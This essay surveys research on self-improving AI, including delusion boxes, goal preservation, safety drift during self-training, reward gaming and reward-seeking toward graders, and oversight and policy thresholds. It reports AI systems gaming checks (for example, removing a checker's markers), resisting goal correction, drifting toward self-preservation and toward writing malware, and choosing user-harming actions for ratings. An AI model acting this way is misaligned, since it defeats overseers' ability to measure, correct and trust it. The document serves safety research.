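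The most self-directed of the four agents behaves best, so self-directed learning is not the source of the problem. The other three fail because they value something that the box can fake. However, the theory treats the world as a program that always responds the same way to the same actions, so it does not cover true randomness. A television showing static would keep ruling out programs forever, and it might hold the knowledge-seeking agent's attention as it does that of an agent that seeks prediction error. An agent that wanted only knowledge might also run experiments that hurt people.

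Requiring proof does not solve the problem either. Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which changes itself only after proving that the change will bring more reward, could still use the box, because faking the reward does bring more of it and the proof would be correct.

The box can also give an agent a strong interest in its own survival. Once the box guarantees a perfect reward, the agent can lose that reward only if something alters its code. In a simple case that Ring and Orseau analyse, the best reinforcement-learning agent then acts exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

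These agents need unlimited computing power, but a very simple learner can fail in a similar way. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used a search algorithm to design an internal reward for agents in small grid worlds. It rewarded them for satisfying four needs: seeing a new view, picking something up, putting it down, and opening or closing a door or box. The reward helped agents learn, even on a task that the search had not used.

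Metoyer then trained new agents with the same reward and gave some of them an extra action that reset all the needs without doing anything else. In a task with a key and a locked door, agents without this action succeeded 83% of the time, averaged over training. Agents with it succeeded 14% of the time, less often than agents with no internal reward. The reset gives agents the internal reward at once, so they no longer get a bonus for picking up the key and opening the door. The search had tested candidate rewards only in worlds without the reset, so its tests could not reveal this weakness.

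### When a rational agent keeps its goals

An agent that can rewrite itself can also cheat by changing its goal instead of the evidence. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, the program can replace its goal of winning with one that every position satisfies perfectly.

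Whether it does so depends on how it calculates the value of an action:

$$Q(a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, u + \gamma V^{\pi} \,\big]$$

Here u scores what happens next, V is the expected value of everything after that, and γ makes later results count for less. For u, the agent could use its present goal or the goal it will have after the change. It could also assume that either its present policy, π, or the changed policy will choose its later moves.

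Suppose the program now wins 60% of its games. After the change, its objective would no longer include winning, and it would win 5%. The table shows the average value per game that three kinds of agent would assign to each option.

| Agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | No change | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future goal | Either | 0.60 | 1.00 |
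| Ignorant | The present goal | The present policy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Realistic | The present goal | The changed policy | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent doesn't care whether it does, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses because it foresees that it would stop trying to win, and it judges that outcome by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing its actions optimally, any change it makes to itself will leave its behaviour just as good by its original goal.

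Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for agents that change themselves only when doing so is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues removed that condition, so an agent that breaks ties at random is also safe. They still assume the agent knows exactly what each change would do, which no real system does.

Keeping a goal is a problem if the designers made a mistake in it, because a realistic agent would resist their attempts to correct it. The agent might also turn off part of its own learning. Designers often have an agent take some random actions so that it keeps discovering things, but each of these lowers the reward the agent expects, so it has a reason to remove them. The theorem also doesn't rule out the delusion box. The chess program could keep its goal of winning and alter the software that reports who has won.

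### Drift in systems that train themselves

Current systems are not ideal rational agents, and they can go wrong without planning to. They pose three risks that need different remedies. Drift occurs when a system becomes less safe as a side effect of learning something else. Gaming occurs when a system scores better on a measure of success without achieving the measure's purpose. Loss of oversight occurs when people no longer see what the system is learning. For example, a program that writes its own lessons for tutoring children could become less careful about what it tells them, raise its marks by setting easier quizzes, or produce so many lessons that nobody reads them.

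The main evidence on drift comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), which uses "misevolution" for unintended harmful changes that result from an agent's self-improvement. In one experiment, Shao, Ren and colleagues trained two models, each with 7 billion weights, for 200 steps using the method of the Absolute Zero Reasoner, which writes and solves its own Python problems. Every ten steps, they gave the models a set of harmful requests and recorded how often the responses were safe. The share of safe responses fluctuated but clearly trended downward.

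The practice problems contained nothing explicitly harmful, so someone checking them for dangerous content would have had no reason to stop the training. Models that had already been trained to be safe were also affected. A 70-billion-parameter assistant model became less safe after training on environments and planning tasks generated by a model. An agent that operates a computer stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

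An agent's behavior can drift even if its weights never change. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work through software problems for three rounds and write down strategies that had helped. They then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6% with the notes. This drift should be easy to undo, because deleting the notes restores the original agent, whereas undoing a change in weights requires a saved copy of the old ones.

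A change in how an agent organises its work can have a similar effect. One system learned to write three solutions to each programming problem and combine them or pick the best. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step favoured detailed solutions, and working malware is more detailed than a harmless imitation.

Shao and colleagues also found that agents often create tools with security flaws and reuse them where the flaws matter. Across eight models, this happened in 65.5% of cases on average. But they did not compare these tools with ones the agents wrote before any self-improvement, so the result does not show that the agents' code became less secure.

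### Would ordinary training do the same?

Self-directed learning is not necessarily the cause of drift. Qi and colleagues, whom Shao and colleagues cite, had earlier found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data that people chose can also weaken its refusals. Shao and colleagues distinguish misevolution from this problem because people can inspect and adjust a dataset they chose, but have less control over data that a system generates as it learns. This difference affects how easily people can prevent the damage, but it does not show that self-training causes more of it.

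A direct comparison would be to train two copies of a model for 200 steps with the same algorithm, one on Python problems it wrote and the other on problems that people collected. If both became unsafe at the same rate, the cause would be training on code rather than the choice of problems. The coding agent needs a similar control. Its notes might have weakened its refusals because they came from its own experience, or because any long list of coding advice makes a model more inclined to write code. Giving it equally long advice written by human programmers would help separate these explanations.

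Simple remedies recover some of the lost safety. The table shows how often three systems refused harmful requests or malicious code. The first two remedies added sentences to the prompt. The coding agent was told to treat its notes as references, not rules, and the second system was told to consider safety when it combined solutions. In the third case, agents were told to assess the safety of software from the internet before deciding whether to turn it into tools.

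| System | Before self-improvement | After | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with notes | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| System that combines three solutions | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Agent that adopts outside software (Qwen3-235B) | No comparison | 7.3% | 69.0% |

The first two remedies restored only about a quarter of what the systems had lost. Extra safety training after self-training raised an Absolute Zero model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. But these were first attempts, and a sentence in a prompt takes almost no effort to add. Safety training might also work better if it took place throughout self-training instead of once at the end.

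Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, report a more encouraging result. Following an earlier OpenAI study, they used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. One open model with 20 billion weights improved on situations it had not practised and on separate tests of alignment, and it became more resistant to prompts designed to make it play a harmful character. The gains were much weaker in other models. The experiment shows that people can sometimes train good behaviour that carries over to new situations. Because it did not involve self-training, it does not show whether such behaviour would survive hundreds of steps of self-chosen practice.

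### Gaming the measure

Drift can happen even if the measure of success is good, but in gaming, the measure itself causes the bad behavior. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that remembered its past conversations and the ratings customers gave it. It behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted a refund the customer had no good claim to, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. Its safety had collapsed by round 60.

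In a larger test, the researchers wrote the past experiences themselves and gave them to seven leading models. In more than 60% of cases, several of these models chose an action that had worked before but was against the interests of the user or the business. One, acting as a medical assistant, told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because reassurance had earned good feedback before. When given no past experiences, none of the models made such choices. The test shows that misleading experience can lead an agent to make bad choices, but not how often agents would collect such experience in real use, because the researchers designed these experiences to be misleading.

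Systems have also gamed the tests that researchers use to measure self-improvement. In PostTrainBench, where agents train small models, some agents trained their models on the test questions or submitted a model that somebody else had already trained. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code. In a side experiment, its developers wanted it to stop making up the results of tools it had not run, but one version earned a perfect score by removing the markers that their checker used to detect made-up results.

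In both cases, the system got around a measure that people had set. People noticed because something outside the system's control recorded what had happened. If the PostTrainBench agents had also written the scoring rules, the same behaviour might have looked like a success.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) let a model with 2 billion weights set its own rewards. After each answer, the model gave itself a reward from 0 to 9, without any criteria, and training made highly rated answers more likely. Most of the 2,400 prompts were moral dilemmas or questions about the model itself. The model could still earn more by writing answers that persuaded it to rate them highly, even though training did not directly reward it for giving high ratings.

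Zhong ran this training 60 times with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, and got 60 different results. Some versions claimed to have feelings, one produced strings of hyphenated nonsense, and another praised its own work as "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10". The untrained model had always identified itself correctly, but trained versions claimed various false identities, including a rival company's model and the guardian angel of China.

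Random differences early in training probably grew because nothing outside the model corrected them. This fits the experiments by Pu and colleagues, in which solvers rewarded for agreeing with themselves collapsed unless a strict filter checked the problems. Zhong calls the work a toy project, and a larger model might have more consistent standards. The prompts also had few right answers, so the model had little to judge answers by except its own taste.

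### Learning to please the grader

A model can game a single test by exploiting a flaw in it, but a reward-seeking model has the more general habit of working out what the grader will reward and producing that. This habit is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards good work, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one whose goal is to do the task well.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model is seeking reward by changing what it believes about its grader. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.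 If a copy's behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference, the model was seeking reward. The researchers changed the model's beliefs through training because it might recognise a statement in its prompt as a test.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
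|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewards completion. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made it honest in nearly every case. A developer who saw only that 9% might conclude that the model valued honesty, when it was mostly doing what it expected to be rewarded for.

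The pattern also appeared in trivial matters of coding style. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more when the documents described users as preferring a different way of writing a loop or a quotation mark. When the documents described a disagreement that did not involve a grader, the effect changed little during training, so it is unlikely that later versions were just better at absorbing any belief from documents.

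The result may not apply to all reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) used the method to compare versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, so it is weaker evidence than the original study. Both findings could be right if reward-seeking requires more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 had, or a more capable model.

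Whether a system learns to seek reward could also depend on how varied its training is. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

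Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, split evenly across several kinds of task. With 10 kinds, it gets 1,000 attempts to learn the tricks of each, but with 1,000 kinds it gets only 10 attempts at each, too few to learn much that is specific to one. A habit of predicting what the grader will check can help with every kind, though, so the model can practise it on all 10,000 attempts.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler model. It found that reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided that training is varied enough and the habit gives an advantage and transfers well between tasks. The post acknowledges that some of its assumptions are unrealistic, such as the assumption that skills learned without thinking about the grader do not help a model that does think about the grader. The argument also applies to desirable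 habits such as reading the question carefully, which is useful in every environment and which varied training should favour just as much.

Designers of self-directed learning systems often reward them for writing varied problems. If the prediction is right, that variety could also encourage a model to learn what its grader rewards. This is especially easy to learn when the same model solves the problems and judges the answers, as in some self-rewarding systems.

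### Adaptability and control

When a system writes its own training problems in response to what it has learned so far, people can't inspect those problems before training begins, as they could with a fixed dataset. The more freely the system adapts, the less people can know in advance about what it will learn. Shao and colleagues make a related point when they list limited control over data among the features that distinguish misevolution from older safety problems.

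Partial limits on what a system can practise can reduce the risk while preserving most of the useful learning. The owner of a household robot could approve every skill before the robot practises it, which would stop it from practising with knives but also from learning anything overnight. She could let it practise whatever it liked and not know what it had learned until morning. Or she could let it choose freely among soft objects, save a copy of it each evening, and test it before it goes near the children. With these limits, the robot would learn less overall but still learn most of what she wanted it to.

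One proposal is to audit the controller that steers learning, such as System M in Dupoux and colleagues' design for an autonomous learner. Because System M works with only a few summary signals, its decisions should be easier to record and check than changes to billions of weights. An auditor could examine which experiences it selected and rejected, and could also feed it false signals to see what it chooses to practise. For example, the signals could indicate that a robot is failing at everything except tasks involving knives.

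Such an audit would catch a controller that seeks out dangerous material, but it would probably have missed the drift in the Absolute Zero models, whose practice problems looked harmless. People therefore also need to test the system's behavior often. The customer-service agent went from stable to unsafe within ten rounds, so someone who tested it only at rounds 50 and 100 could have missed the problem for 40 rounds.

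The tests also need enough questions to detect infrequent failures. Shao and colleagues used ten questions each time, which was enough to notice a collapse. But if an agent gives an unsafe answer 5% of the time, a ten-question test has about a 60% chance of missing the problem, compared with less than 1% for a 100-question test.

### Thresholds in company policies and law

AI companies have set thresholds for self-improvement in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. The signs of this would be an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a new generation of models developed in a fifth of the time it took in 2024,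 with that pace lasting several months. OpenAI says it will halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The second sign could come late. If research ran five times as fast, the three months needed to confirm the speedup would see as much progress as 15 months at the old pace. The first sign would give earlier warning, but it depends on whether an agent is better than human scientists, which is difficult to measure.

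Anthropic's policy in 2025 used a different kind of threshold, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. People can make fewer and fewer of the decisions without a model crossing a threshold based on full automation. For example, Claude came to lead about a quarter of the company's model research without doing any of it fully autonomously.

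Laws mostly use the amount of training computation to decide which AI models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act's introductory text mentions models that train other models as a possible source of such risk, but sets no level of self-improvement at which new duties begin. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The second duty is relevant to self-improving systems because a company would probably use one in its own research before selling it.

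None of these thresholds depends on who sets the training objective. Zhong's model chose its own rewards, but it was far too small to reach any of the thresholds. A company could automate all its research and cross the highest threshold while people still decided what counted as a better model. Policies could add a separate trigger for any system that can change how its own success is measured, whatever its size or speed. Developers of a small research model might only have to keep records, while a company would need outside review before letting a frontier model do this.

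### The case that people can manage these risks

People still control the final measure of success in every practical self-improvement system described so far, apart from Zhong's toy experiment, so they can detect and reverse most failures. If a model gets worse on a test it can't alter, its developers can return to an earlier version. They can also include safety in the measure, so that a version that solves more problems but refuses fewer harmful requests counts as worse. For example, developers could easily add a safety score to the rule the Darwin Gödel Machine uses to pick agents from its archive.

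A modest amount of human judgement can also help keep learning on course. For example, Pu and colleagues used a filter and Bailey and colleagues rewrote the scoring instructions, but neither team had to choose every problem.

But keeping control of the measure is not enough if the system can reach it or if it leaves out something important. Agents broke the rules that people set for PostTrainBench. Metoyer's agents learned to press the reset even though they still received a reward for completing the task. Shao and colleagues found drift that did not show up in the scores the systems were trying to raise, because those scores covered only coding or other skills. People need to keep the measure out of the system's reach, include safety in it, and check some of the system's work directly.

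This argument is fairly convincing for current systems. Researchers who looked for the failures could see them, and saved weights, separate graders and regular safety tests are ordinary engineering. The argument is weaker for a capable model that seeks reward, because it would also try to do well on the safety tests, and restoring saved weights helps only if someone notices a problem. Developers would have to compare how the model acts when it expects different things to earn a reward, as Højmark and colleagues did, and not rely on its scores alone.
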